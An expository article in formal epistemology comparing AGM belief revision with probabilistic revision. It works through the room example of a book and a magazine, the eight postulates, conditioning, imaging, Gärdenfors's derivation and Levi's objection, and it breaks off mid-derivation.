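# How AGM belief revision and probabilistic belief revision are related

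## Two ways to model a change of mind

Belief revision is the study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information. Two families of formal theory address this question. AGM belief revision is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published the theory in 1985. It treats belief as all-or-nothing: an agent believes a sentence, believes its negation, or suspends judgement. Probabilistic belief revision treats belief as a matter of degree, measured from 0 to 1. Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* illustrates the difference with two sentences, "Ann believes that it will rain tomorrow" and "Ann is 95% confident that it will rain tomorrow." Both can be true of Ann at the same time, and a weather report that changes her confidence may also change her belief.

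The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces the all-or-nothing theory to two lines of work. Computer scientists needed procedures for changing a database, and philosophers, notably Isaac Levi, were asking when people should give up something they accept. Alchourrón and Makinson came to the subject from studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors came to it from the logic of conditional sentences. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes their model as still the dominant one. The probabilistic approach is much older, and its main rule goes back to Thomas Bayes in the eighteenth century.

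### Belief sets and expansion

A possible world is one complete way things could be, described by the truth value of every basic sentence. Using the term requires no metaphysical assumptions. As Genin explains in *Full & Partial Belief*, worlds need only be detailed enough to capture the distinctions that matter to the agent.

*Four Approaches to Supposition* (Eva, Shear and Fitelson 2022) retells an example from 1980s computer science. Philippa looks through a door into a dim room that holds a table, a book and a magazine. She is sure that one of the two items is on the table and the other on the floor, but she cannot see which is on the floor. Write b for "the book is on the floor" and m for "the magazine is on the floor". There are four worlds, named for what is on the floor: "only the book", "only the magazine", "both" and "neither".

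Philippa's belief set, K, contains every sentence she accepts. It is closed under logic, which means that whatever follows from sentences in K is also in K. No real person believes all the consequences of her beliefs, so Levi interpreted K as what the agent is committed to believing, whether or not she has worked it out.

A belief set can be described equivalently as a set of worlds. [K] is the set of worlds in which everything in K is true, and [p] is the set of worlds in which the sentence p is true. For Philippa, [K] contains "only the book" and "only the magazine". The fewer worlds an agent leaves open, the more she believes. If she leaves all four open, she believes only logical truths. If she leaves none open, her beliefs contradict each other, which commits her to every sentence in the language because everything follows from a contradiction.

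The easy kind of change is expansion. The agent adds p to what she already believes, closes under logic and removes nothing:

K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p})

Cn(…) stands for all the logical consequences of the sentences in the brackets. In terms of worlds, expansion drops every open world in which p is false, so [K+p] is the overlap of [K] and [p]. If Philippa expands by b, the one open world left is "only the book". But if she learns that both items are on the floor, this contradicts K, so no open world is left and expansion leaves her believing every sentence. She needs revision, which can also remove beliefs.

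### The eight postulates

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson set out conditions that any rational revision should meet, rather than starting from one particular procedure for choosing which beliefs to give up. In what follows, K∗p is the belief set after revision by p, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∈ means "is a member of" and ⊆ means "is contained in".

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
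| 1. Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The new belief set contains all its own consequences. |
| 2. Success | p ∈ K∗p | The agent accepts the new information. |
| 3. Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | Revision adds nothing beyond what expansion would add. |
| 4. Preservation | If ¬p ∉ K, then K ⊆ K∗p | If the new information is consistent with the old beliefs, the agent gives none of them up. |
| 5. Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K∗p | Consistent news leads to consistent beliefs. |
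| 6. Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K∗p = K∗q | The wording of the news makes no difference. |
| 7. Superexpansion | K∗(p∧q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q | Learning p and q together gives the agent nothing beyond what she gets by learning p and then simply adding q. |
| 8. Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)+q ⊆ K∗(p∧q) | If q is consistent with her beliefs after learning p, learning the two together gives her at least that much. |

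Four of these (Closure, Success, Consistency and Extensionality) constrain the result of a revision whatever the agent believed before. Success is the contested one, because a sensible person may find some reports too implausible to accept. Inclusion and Preservation connect the new beliefs to the old ones.

Under Inclusion, when Philippa learns b, she may believe only what follows from b together with her old beliefs. She may not also conclude that the magazine is a copy of *Vogue*. If the new information p contradicts K, Inclusion rules nothing out, because K+p then contains every sentence.

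Preservation sets the matching lower bound on K∗p, and it too applies only when p is consistent with K. In that case, K∗p contains all of K by Preservation, p by Success, and their consequences by Closure, so it contains all of K+p. By Inclusion, it contains nothing else. Revision by consistent information is therefore the same as expansion, so when Philippa learns b, she must end up believing "only the book".

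Preservation is a strong condition, because evidence can count against a belief without contradicting it. A traveller might believe that her train will be on time and then learn that it is snowing. The news is consistent with her belief, since trains sometimes run on time in snow. If she drops the belief, AGM can count her as rational only if she already believed that it was not snowing. In general, Preservation implies that an agent who would give up a belief on learning p must already believe ¬p. Much of the conflict between the two theories comes from this requirement. It will seem odd to someone who thinks in degrees of confidence, because learning p can lower her confidence in a belief even if she previously believed neither p nor ¬p.

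Superexpansion and Subexpansion extend Inclusion and Preservation to pairs of possible inputs. Eva and colleagues point out that, if revising by a logical truth changes nothing, Superexpansion implies Inclusion and Subexpansion implies Preservation. For example, if p in Superexpansion is a logical truth, then K∗p is K and learning "p and q" amounts to learning q, so Superexpansion becomes K∗q ⊆ K+q, which is Inclusion.

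### Ranking the worlds

The postulates restrict revision without giving a recipe for it. The recipe uses a plausibility order, a ranking of the worlds with ties allowed, and Huber (2013), in *Belief Revision I*, states its conditions. Any two worlds are comparable. The ranking is transitive, so that if w is at least as plausible as v, and v at least as plausible as u, then w is at least as plausible as u. Every non-empty set of worlds has most plausible members. And the most plausible worlds of all are exactly those in [K], the ones the agent believes possible. To revise by p, the agent looks at the worlds where p is true and keeps the most plausible of them:

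[K∗p] = the worlds w in [p] such that w is at least as plausible as every other world in [p]

Adam Grove proved in 1988 that every plausibility order yields, by this recipe, a revision that satisfies all eight postulates, and that every such revision comes from some plausibility order. Grove represented the order as a nest of spheres around [K], and the agent moves outwards until she first reaches a world where p holds. *Propositional Knowledge Base Revision and Minimal Change* (Katsuno and Mendelzon, 1992) gives a version of the result for languages with finitely many basic sentences.

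The postulates follow easily from the ranking. If some world in [K] makes p true, that world is already at the top of the ranking, so the most plausible p-worlds are the overlap of [K] and [p]. This gives Inclusion and Preservation. If some of the most plausible p-worlds also make q true, they are the most plausible worlds where both hold, which gives Superexpansion and Subexpansion. In a finite language, we can also derive the ranking from the postulates, because every set of worlds has a sentence true at exactly those worlds. To compare w with v, we revise K by the sentence true at only those two worlds and check which of them remain possible. If only one does, it ranks higher, and if both do, they tie. Superexpansion and Subexpansion then guarantee that these pairwise results fit into one transitive ranking.

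Grove's argument for infinite languages contained an error. Priest and Tanaka found it and gave two repairs in *On An Error In Grove's Proof*. At one step, Grove assumed that any set of worlds can be recovered from the sentences true in all of them. But if one world is removed from the set of all worlds of an infinite language, the only sentences true in all the remaining worlds are the logical truths, which are also true in the removed world. This problem cannot arise with finitely many worlds.

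An agent's belief set does not determine her ranking of possible worlds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Both then learn that the party will not support it. Abe still believes that Smith will vote for it. Bob had held that Smith would vote for the subsidy if and only if her party backed it, so he now believes that she will not. They began with the same belief set but ranked the worlds it ruled out differently. AGM theory therefore needs the ranking as well as the belief set. It returns a new belief set but no new ranking, so a second revision requires further rules.

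The requirement that ties be transitive can be challenged. Robert Stalnaker built a counterexample to a close relative of Subexpansion, and Lin adapts it. An agent believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. Suppose she learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots. She then leaves open whether both are Italian or both are French, and still believes that Satie is French. Suppose instead that she learns, in a single message, that all three are compatriots. It seems reasonable for her to leave open that all three are Italian. But Subexpansion requires her to conclude that all three are French, because "Verdi and Satie are compatriots" is consistent with what she would believe after learning only that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots.

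Her reaction implies a ranking in which all-French ties with both all-Italian and "Verdi and Bizet Italian, Satie French", yet all-Italian is less plausible than the latter. This is impossible if ties are transitive. The AGM answer, all-French, has some support, since it makes only one of her original beliefs false, while all-Italian makes two false. But it is hard to see why every rational agent should have to rank possibilities by counting false beliefs.

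### Degrees of belief and conditioning

When there are finitely many possible worlds, a probability function P gives each one a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the sum of the numbers given to the worlds where it is true. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti held that an agent's probabilities show most directly in the bets the agent will accept. In our example, Philippa gives 0.7 to "only the book", 0.3 to "only the magazine" and 0 to the other two worlds.

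P's support and top connect it with the all-or-nothing picture. The support is the set of worlds with positive probability, and the top is the set of sentences with probability 1. A sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is true at every world in the support, so the top is a logically closed belief set whose open worlds are the worlds in the support. For Philippa, this belief set is K.

The standard way to change probabilities is conditioning:

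P(q | p) = P(p ∧ q) / P(p), provided that P(p) > 0

To condition on p, an agent drops the worlds where p is false and rescales the probabilities of the others to add up to 1, keeping their ratios. When Philippa conditions on b, she drops "only the magazine", and the probability of "only the book" rises to 0.7/0.7 = 1. AGM revision leaves the same single world.

The proviso matters if Philippa learns that both items are on the floor, which she gave probability 0, because the formula would have her divide 0 by 0. AGM revision still works here, because her plausibility order covers all four worlds. Conditioning can never raise a world's probability from 0. *Imagining Probabilistic Belief Change as Imaging (Technical Report)* (2017) mentions a school of thought, traced to Gärdenfors, that for this reason treats conditioning as the probabilistic form of expansion and only a restricted form of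 revision. One way to avoid the problem is to use a Popper function, which takes conditional probability as basic and so gives it a value even when the condition has probability 0.

Conditioning also assumes that the agent becomes certain of what she learns. Often she does not; she gets a glimpse in bad light. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey generalised the rule to evidence that moves a sentence e to some new probability x short of 1:

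P′(q) = x · P(q | e) + (1 − x) · P(q | ¬e)

Jeffrey's rule changes the total probability of the e-worlds and of the other worlds, but keeps the ratios within each group the same. An observer less sure about the room than Philippa might give 0.4 to "only the book", 0.2 to "both" and 0.4 to "only the magazine", so that b has probability 0.6. If a glimpse raises b to 0.9, the two b-worlds go to 0.6 and 0.3, still two to one, and "only the magazine" falls to 0.1. When x = 1, Jeffrey's rule is ordinary conditioning. Like conditioning, it can't be applied when e starts at 0, because P(q | e) is then undefined.

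### When the world itself changes

In all these cases Philippa gets news about a room in which nothing has moved. Now suppose a robot goes in with orders to make sure that the book is on the floor and to touch nothing else. When it comes out, Philippa knows that b is true, just as she would if someone had switched on the light and shown her. But she should not draw the same conclusion, because if only the book was on the floor before, nothing has changed, and if only the magazine was, both are there now.

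Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave this kind of change its theory. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), they separated revision, for new information about a static world, from update, for news that the world has changed; their everyday example of an update is a database entry that raises Joe's salary by 5%. The KM update of K by p, written K⋄p, works on one world at a time:

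[K⋄p] = all the worlds that are, for some w in [K], among the p-worlds closest to w

In update, each world w has its own ranking of worlds by closeness, with w first, whereas AGM revision uses a single ranking around the whole of [K]. The Winslett identity, which appears in *Constructive modelings for theory change* (1996), defines update in terms of revision. The updated beliefs are those common to all the results of treating each open world as the agent's complete opinion and revising that opinion by p.

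For Philippa, the b-world closest to "only the book" is that world itself, and the b-world closest to "only the magazine" is "both", since the magazine stays where it was. Updating by b leaves these two worlds open. She loses her belief that exactly one item is on the floor, although b was consistent with it, so Preservation fails. *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno 2024) compares the axioms for update and revision. Update satisfies Inclusion but only a weak form of Preservation, which says that updating by p changes nothing if the agent already believes p.

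The probabilistic operation that treats worlds one at a time is imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced. Lewis (1976), in *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities*, assumed that for every world there is a single closest p-world. Imaging P on p moves the probability of each world where p is false to its closest p-world:

P_p(w) = P(w) + the sum of P(v) over all worlds v outside [p] whose closest p-world is w, if w is in [p]

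P_p(w) = 0, if w is not in [p]

Imaging moves probability between worlds without rescaling it. When Philippa images on b, "only the book" keeps its 0.7, and the 0.3 from "only the magazine" moves to "both". Imaging also works when the new information has probability 0. If she images on "both items are on the floor", all her probability moves to that world.

| World | Before | After conditioning on b | After imaging on b | Open after AGM revision by b | Open after KM update by b |
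|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the book | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | yes | yes |
| Only the magazine | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | no | yes |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |

Lewis observed that conditioning and imaging are each the smallest change that makes b certain, but in different senses. Imaging moves no probability to a less similar world than it has to, and conditioning preserves the ratios between the probabilities of sentences that imply b.

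Gärdenfors dropped Lewis's strong assumption of a single closest world. If a world has several equally close p-worlds, its probability can be divided among them. *Revising Incompletely Specified Convex Probabilistic Belief Bases* (2016) gives a version that divides it equally. Flaminio, Godo and Rosella (2025), in *Conditionals Based on Selection Functions, Modal Operators and Probabilities*, go further and let a separate function determine the shares. At this level of generality, conditioning is a kind of imaging. If the probability of every world outside [p] is divided among all the p-worlds in proportion to the probability they already have, a p-world w ends with P(w) + P(¬p) · P(w)/P(p). This simplifies to P(w)/P(p), which is the probability w has under conditioning.

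The result of imaging depends on which worlds count as close. Philippa's 0.3 went to "both" because that world differs from "only the magazine" in the position of one object. If the closest b-world had been "only the book", where the two objects have swapped places, imaging would have given the same answer as conditioning. Bonanno uses this freedom in defining closeness to model revision and update in one framework. In it, an agent's new beliefs are the consequents of the conditionals she already believes, and the difference between the two operations lies in the conditions on closeness. Katsuno and Mendelzon called conditioning a probabilistic version of revision and imaging a probabilistic version of update, though the pairing of imaging with update is disputed.

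### One agent, two kinds of change

The columns of the table match so neatly partly because Philippa is certain of everything she believes. Most beliefs fall short of certainty. Suppose that she counts a probability of 0.7 as enough for belief, so that at first she believes that only the book is on the floor. Then the light comes on and she sees the magazine on the floor. Conditioning takes her to "only the magazine" with probability 1. AGM revision takes her to whichever m-world is highest in her plausibility order, and the eight postulates allow that to be "both", a world to which she gave probability 0.

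An agent with both beliefs and probabilities can update her beliefs in two ways. She can form beliefs from her probabilities and then revise those beliefs, or she can condition her probabilities and form beliefs from the result. If the two methods give different beliefs, she needs either a reason to trust one over the other or a way to choose her beliefs and plausibility order so that the methods always agree.

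## Belief as certainty: deriving AGM revision from probability revision

The simplest way to make the two methods agree is to let the probabilities settle everything. On a view that Peter Gärdenfors proposed, an agent believes exactly those sentences to which she gives probability 1. Her belief set K is then the top of her probability function P, written t(P). When she learns p, she revises P, and her new belief set is the top of the result:

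K∗p = t(P∗p)

The star on the left is AGM revision, and the star on the right is an operation on probability functions. P∗p cannot always be conditioning, because news that contradicts Philippa's certainties has probability 0 for her, and conditioning on it is undefined. The view therefore needs a theory of probability revision that also covers such news.

A probability threshold for belief below 1 would seem more realistic, but it can make beliefs jointly inconsistent. In a large lottery, "this ticket will lose" is highly probable for every ticket, and so is "some ticket will win", yet these sentences cannot all be true. Sentences with probability 1 never conflict in this way when there are finitely many worlds.

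### Four axioms for revising probabilities

*The dynamics of belief* (Gärdenfors 1986) gives postulates for revising probability functions, much as the AGM theory does for belief sets. *On Probabilistic Representation of Nonprobabilistic Belief Revision* (Lindström and Rabinowicz 1989) uses four axioms, which hold for every probability function P and all consistent sentences p and q.

1. (P∗p)(p) = 1. The agent becomes certain of what she learns.
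2. If P(p) > 0, then P∗p = P(· | p). If the news had some probability, she conditions on it.
3. If p and q are logically equivalent, then P∗p = P∗q.
4. If (P∗p)(q) > 0, then P∗(p∧q) = (P∗p)(· | q). If q has some probability after she learns p, then learning both at once has the same effect as learning p and then conditioning on q.

Gärdenfors showed that the AGM postulates follow if K∗p is defined as the top of P∗p. Closure and Consistency hold because the top of any probability function is consistent and closed under logical consequence. Axiom 1 implies Success, and axiom 3 implies Extensionality.

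The other four postulates rest on the fact that conditioning on p expands the top, K, by p. A sentence q has probability 1 after conditioning on p exactly when P(p∧q) = P(p), or equivalently P(p∧¬q) = 0. This holds exactly when "if p then q" has probability 1 and so belongs to K. And "if p then q" belongs to K exactly when q follows from K together with p, and so is in K+p.

If ¬p is not in K, then ¬p has probability below 1, so P(p) > 0. By axiom 2 the agent conditions on p, so K∗p = K+p, which gives Inclusion and Preservation. If ¬p is in K, both postulates hold trivially.

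The same reasoning applies with P∗p in place of P. If ¬q is not in K∗p, then (P∗p)(q) > 0, so by axiom 4, K∗(p∧q) equals (K∗p)+q. This gives both Superexpansion and Subexpansion. If ¬q is in K∗p, only Superexpansion applies, and it holds trivially.

Preservation is therefore a theorem, although it looked odd for someone who thinks in degrees of confidence. Conditioning can lower a high probability, but never a probability of 1. On this view, the traveller who drops her belief about the train when she hears of snow never had that belief, because she was not certain. This defence of Preservation is simple, but it implies that people have few beliefs about everyday matters such as trains.

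The axioms require very little of an agent who learns a sentence to which she gave probability 0. Lindström and Rabinowicz note that the axioms allow a rule of maximal caution, under which she keeps only that sentence and its consequences. An agent who finds out that she was wrong about one magazine could therefore lose all her other contingent beliefs. The AGM postulates allow this too.

### Popper functions

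An agent who can revise by any consistent sentence in effect has a Popper function, which covers even conditions of probability 0. It assigns a number Π(q | p) to every sentence q and every consistent sentence p, under four conditions:

- Π(p | p) = 1.
- For any fixed p, Π(· | p) is a probability function.
- Logically equivalent conditions give the same probabilities.
- Π(p∧q | r) = Π(p | r) · Π(q | p∧r), whenever both sides have a value.

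In *Probability, Rational Belief, and Belief Change*, Morgan describes someone about to toss a coin who assigns probability 0.5 to heads, 0.5 to tails and 0 to the coin landing on its edge. A Popper function can set Π(edge | edge) to 1 and Π(heads | edge) to 0, which is how anyone would react to seeing the coin on its edge. It also sets Π(heads | heads or edge) to 1. Morgan points out that such a function distinguishes what the agent takes to be false from what she takes to be impossible. An ordinary probability function assigns 0 to both.

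A probability revision operation amounts to a choice, for each probability function P, of one Popper function that agrees with P when the condition is a logical truth. Given an operation that satisfies the four axioms, we can hold P fixed and define Π(q | p) as (P∗p)(q). The only condition on Popper functions that is not immediate is the multiplication rule. If (P∗r)(p) > 0, then by axiom 4, Π(q | p∧r) is Π(p∧q | r) divided by Π(p | r), and multiplying through gives the rule. If (P∗r)(p) = 0, both sides of the rule are 0. In the other direction, if we choose such a Popper function Π for each P and define (P∗p)(q) as Π(q | p), the resulting operation satisfies the axioms. Morgan notes that Gärdenfors had asserted the equivalence of his postulates and Popper's axioms without proof.

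A Popper function covers only one revision of one probability function. To revise again, the agent needs the Popper function assigned to P∗p.

### The non-uniqueness problem

The derivation started from a probability function, but AGM revision K∗p seems to take only a belief set and a sentence as inputs. Many probability functions assign probability 1 to the same sentences, and Lindström and Rabinowicz showed that K∗p therefore has no unique value.

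Suppose Philippa's colleague Oscar looks through the same door. Like her, he is certain that exactly one item is on the floor, but he thinks it is probably the magazine. Both then learn that the two items are in the same place, which each had given probability 0.

| World | Philippa before | Philippa after | Oscar before | Oscar after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the book | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Only the magazine | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
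| Both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A single revision operation can produce both results. Each probability function gets an ordered list of fallback functions, starting with itself. To revise by p, the agent takes the first function on the list that gives p a positive probability and conditions it on p. The next function on Philippa's list gives "both" probability 1, and the one after that gives "neither" probability 1. Oscar's list has these two in the opposite order. Axioms 1 to 3 clearly hold. Any function that gives p probability 0 also gives p∧q probability 0, so the agent uses the same function to revise by either. Axiom 4 then holds because conditioning on p and then on q is the same as conditioning on p∧q.

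Philippa and Oscar started with the same belief set, K, so K∗p should be the same for both. Yet she believes that both items are on the floor, and he believes that neither is. The example of Abe and Bob showed the same gap in AGM theory, where a belief set does not determine a ranking of the worlds. If K∗p describes one agent at one time, this is not a problem, because the agent's Popper function determines the result. It becomes a problem when revision is supposed to apply to any belief set without further information about the agent. Lindström and Rabinowicz examined five ways of dealing with it.

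### Requiring Top Equivalence

The most direct response is to add an axiom under which agents with the same certainties keep the same certainties after any news:

Top Equivalence: if t(P) = t(Q), then t(P∗p) = t(Q∗p).

The four axioms do not imply this, as Philippa and Oscar show. Each axiom concerns the revisions of one probability function, while Top Equivalence compares the revisions of different functions. The axioms are consistent with Top Equivalence, however, because all five conditions hold if all agents share one list of fallback functions and use it only when the news had probability 0.

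A natural strengthening, monotonicity, does fail. It requires that if Q is certain of everything P is certain of, this remains so after both learn p (if t(P) ⊆ t(Q), then t(P∗p) ⊆ t(Q∗p)). Gärdenfors proved that this contradicts the axioms whenever there are at least three mutually exclusive possibilities. In the room example, suppose Nadia is certain that neither item is on the floor. Tom and Una each give 0.5 to "neither", but Tom gives the other 0.5 to "only the book" and Una gives it to "only the magazine". Nadia is therefore certain of everything that either of them is certain of. All three now learn that exactly one item is on the floor. Tom and Una condition, so he becomes certain that it is the book and she becomes certain that it is the magazine. Monotonicity would make Nadia certain of both, which is impossible.

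The proof needs news that Nadia had ruled out and the others had not. Restricted Monotonicity excludes that case because it applies only if P(p) = 0 or Q(p) > 0. It is consistent with the four axioms and still implies Top Equivalence, but Lindström and Rabinowicz give a counterexample to it. Someone is certain that Tweety is not a penguin and that Tweety can fly, and gives probability 0.5 to "penguins cannot fly". If she learned that Tweety is a penguin, she would still believe that Tweety can fly. Suppose instead that she first learns that penguins cannot fly. Since this had probability 0.5, she conditions on it and keeps all her certainties. If she then learns that Tweety is a penguin, she may well give up the belief that Tweety can fly. Restricted Monotonicity rules this out, since she had more certainties in the second case and the news had probability 0 in both.

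Top Equivalence is weaker, so the Tweety case does not refute it. Lindström and Rabinowicz argue against it with the case of Castor and Pollux, who have the same principles of revision and the same certainties, including two independent sentences x and y. Castor gives a high probability to something that strongly supports x and a low probability to something that strongly supports y. Pollux does the opposite. Both then learn that x and y are not both true. It seems reasonable for Castor to keep x and for Pollux to keep y. David Makinson suggested a similar case of two detectives who agree on the few certain facts, though one tends to suspect a woman and the other whoever profited. If one of those facts turns out to be false, the detectives may become certain of different things.

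These examples appeal to intuition, and a defender of Top Equivalence could insist that Castor should suspend judgement between x and y. But the principle also implies that no difference in probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 can ever affect what an agent is certain of after a surprise. This is hard to accept for anyone who takes degrees of belief seriously.

### Keeping only the common part

We could instead let K∗p contain only the sentences that are in t(P∗p) for every P whose top is K. If Philippa and Oscar were the only candidates, K∗p would leave open whether both items are on the floor or neither is. A drawback is that K∗p need not be anyone's belief set. Here it is neither Philippa's new belief set nor Oscar's, although both started with K.

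The other cost is that Subexpansion fails. Suppose Philippa and Oscar are certain that both items are on the table. Philippa thinks a child has probably been in the room, and Oscar thinks it was probably a cat. If anything has fallen, she would conclude that the child swept everything off, while he would conclude that the cat pushed off one item, most likely the magazine. When they learn that at least one item is on the floor, she becomes certain that both are, and he becomes certain that only the magazine is. The common part of their beliefs includes "the magazine is on the floor" but doesn't settle whether the book is, so adding "the book is on the floor" implies that both are. Suppose instead that they learn directly that the book is on the floor. Philippa concludes that both are, but Oscar concludes that only the book is. The common part now doesn't settle whether the magazine is on the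 floor, although Subexpansion requires it to include the claim that it is.

Each agent's own revisions satisfy axiom 4, and the failure comes from taking their common part. Lindström and Rabinowicz show that Subexpansion holds again if, for every belief set, some probability function is the most cautious under every possible revision, but they find no good reason to assume this.

### Choosing one probability function for each belief set

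A base function b picks, for each belief set K, one probability function whose top is K. Then K∗p is the top of b(K)∗p, and the AGM postulates hold whichever base function we choose. The choice is arbitrary, but it matters on the second revision. After learning p, an agent who works with probabilities has the function b(K)∗p, while an agent who works with beliefs has K∗p, to which b assigns the function b(K∗p). The two functions have the same top, but revising them on the next surprise may give different beliefs. Lindström and Rabinowicz therefore ask for a base function that passes a tracking test, under which both routes lead to the same beliefs after any sequence of news. They could not determine whether every probability revision operation has such a base function.

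They did prove a result in the opposite direction, for any AGM revision operation on finitely axiomatisable belief sets. Let Q be a probability function that gives probability 1 only to logical truths, and let b(K) be Q conditioned on the conjunction of K's axioms. If P(p) > 0, revising P by p means conditioning on p. If P(p) = 0, the AGM operation revises the belief set t(P) by p, and the new probability function is the one b assigns to the result. This probability revision satisfies the four axioms and Top Equivalence, and its base function passes the tracking test. For belief sets of this type, therefore, the probability axioms imply no qualitative postulate beyond those of AGM.

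For example, let Q give 0.25 to each of the four worlds, and let an AGM revision treat "both" and "neither" as equally plausible. If Philippa learns that the items are in the same place, she gives 0.5 to "both" and 0.5 to "neither", whatever probabilities she had before. AGM revision determines which worlds she still considers possible, and Q then determines their probabilities. Theories that deliberately use this order give up the aim of deriving revision from probability.

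### Allowing several results

Revision could also be a relation that permits several results for the same belief set and piece of news. A new belief set B would be a permitted result of revising K by p whenever some probability function with top K has top B after revision by p. If K is revised by the news that the items are in the same place, the permitted results include Philippa's and Oscar's new belief sets.

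This approach suits an observer who knows an agent's certainties and her principles of revision but not her probabilities. It works less well for a sequence of revisions. If we chain two single revisions, the second may start from a probability function that has the right top but that no agent who began with K could have reached. Lindström and Rabinowicz conclude that repeated revision would need a separate relation.

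Olsson (2007), in *Lindström and Rabinowicz on relational belief revision*, objects that the agent must still end up in one state of belief. She may choose arbitrarily between two equally good actions, but not between two equally good theories when deciding which to believe fully. Olsson thinks she should believe only what the theories have in common. The objection does not apply to the observer's reading, on which the agent has definite probabilities that settle which theory to believe. But on that reading the relation does not help the agent decide what to believe.

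### Treating belief states as basic

The remaining response is that revision operates on belief states rather than belief sets. An agent's belief state has a probability function and a belief set, which is the top of that function. The AGM postulates still follow from the probability axioms, and the non-uniqueness problem disappears because Philippa and Oscar are in different states. Lindström and Rabinowicz favour this response, the relational one, or a combination of the two. The weakness of the belief-state response is that they leave the belief state unanalysed, so it explains little about why Philippa and Oscar diverge.

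*A Basis for AGM Revision in Bayesian Probability Revision* (Hansson 2023) uses infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than every ordinary positive number, instead of a Popper function. Suppose that Philippa gives an infinitesimal ε to "both" and the far smaller ε² to "neither", and that the other two worlds have almost exactly 0.7 and 0.3. She believes whatever has probability 1 or infinitesimally less, so her belief set is the same as before. If she conditions on the items being in the same place, the probability of "both" rises to ε/(ε + ε²), which equals 1/(1 + ε). That is infinitesimally below 1, so she believes that both are on the floor. Oscar gives ε² to "both" and ε to "neither", so he comes to believe that neither is.

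The sizes of the infinitesimals thus serve as a plausibility order. Hansson proved that for a finite language, if only contradictions have probability 0, the resulting changes of belief are exactly the AGM revisions, except that the agent ignores a contradictory input instead of coming to believe everything. Hansson uses the infinitesimals to model how the agent would react to surprises, without suggesting that people hold infinitesimal degrees of belief.

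### Levi's objection

Isaac Levi rejected the identification of full belief with probability 1, on which this approach depends. In *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?* (1999), he agrees that whatever an agent fully believes has probability 1, but denies the converse. He describes an agent by her set of full beliefs, which determines what she counts as seriously possible, and separately by a "confirmational commitment", a rule that gives the probabilities she should have for each set of full beliefs she might adopt.

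If someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, the probability that the game ends after finitely many tosses is 1, yet it might go on forever, and a sensible player does not rule that out. Levi's other example is a statistician who estimates an unknown quantity and spreads her probability evenly over the whole real line. If she divides the line into intervals of equal length, each has probability 0. If probability 1 were enough for full belief, she would fully believe of every interval that the quantity is not in it, and also that it is in one of them.

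Gärdenfors asked what a sentence needs, beyond probability 1, to count as fully believed. Levi answered that the agent must not treat its falsehood as a serious possibility. He added that full beliefs are true or false, so someone who adopts one risks error, while a probability judgement short of full belief is neither true nor false. Reasons for changing one may therefore not be reasons for changing the other. Gärdenfors objected that Levi's scheme leaves no room for Jeffrey's rule, and Levi replied that the rule changes the confirmational commitment but not the full beliefs.

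Gärdenfors can be defended against the statistician's example, but not the coin example, because the standard probability axioms forbid an even spread over the whole line. They require countable additivity, which means that if infinitely many separate intervals, listed one by one, make up the line, their probabilities must add up to 1. The even spread gives each interval probability 0, so the sum is 0. The defence doesn't cover the coin because a player can satisfy countable additivity and still give probability 0 to an endless game.

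Restricting the view to finitely many worlds is more promising. An agent can then give positive probability to every world she takes seriously, in which case probability 1 coincides with full belief, but she does not have to. Suppose the person in Morgan's example gives probability 0 to the coin landing on its edge but does not fully believe that it won't. News that it has landed on its edge would then be consistent with her beliefs, so Preservation would require her to keep them all. But Preservation cannot be derived for this case, because axiom 2 applies only to news with positive probability.

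Levi concedes that if conditional probability is basic, the serious possibilities can be identified with the conditions for which it is defined, and the agent's full beliefs then follow from her probabilities. This would suit someone who, like Bruno de Finetti, does not require countable additivity. But the Popper functions that Lindström and Rabinowicz use are defined for every consistent condition, so by this test an agent would fully believe only logical truths. A defender of Gärdenfors could restrict the conditions to those compatible with the agent's beliefs, but the Popper function would then be undefined for information that contradicts those beliefs, which is the case Popper functions were needed to handle.

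When Levi's own agent receives such news, she instead decides which beliefs to give up, adds the new information, and then gets her new probabilities from her confirmational commitment. But the probabilities do not determine which beliefs to give up, so she needs an independent theory of belief change.

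## Classical revision first, probabilities second

After a surprise, Levi's agent revises her beliefs first and her probabilities afterwards, and this order gives a general method of linking the two theories. In the revision step, an AGM revision determines which worlds she leaves open after the news. In the weighting step, she distributes her probability over those worlds and gives every other world probability 0.

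AGM revision can handle any consistent evidence, but it doesn't assign probabilities to the worlds the agent still considers possible. Conditioning does, but only if the evidence had positive probability. In *Imagining Probabilistic Belief Change as Imaging*, Rens and Meyer (2017) look for a single operation that works whether or not the evidence contradicts current beliefs, and they base one of their proposals on revising classically first and then assigning probabilities.

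Game theorists have the same need, because a player sometimes has to choose a move at a point she was certain the game would not reach. In a textbook on game theory, Bonanno (2015) uses AGM theory to justify perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies what players believe at such points as well as what they do. The better-known sequential equilibrium takes those beliefs to be limits of ordinary conditional probabilities as the chance of an unexpected move shrinks to 0. Bonanno finds the meaning of that condition unclear. He instead requires AGM consistency and Bayesian consistency separately, which resembles the two steps here.

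### Deriving the four axioms

Suppose there are finitely many worlds, and let Ω be the set of all of them. Let E be the set of worlds where the news is true, and f(E) the set of worlds the agent leaves open after revising by it. By Grove's theorem, f(E) contains the most plausible worlds in E, and f(Ω) is [K], the worlds she left open before the news. For non-empty E and F, the AGM postulates come down to three facts:

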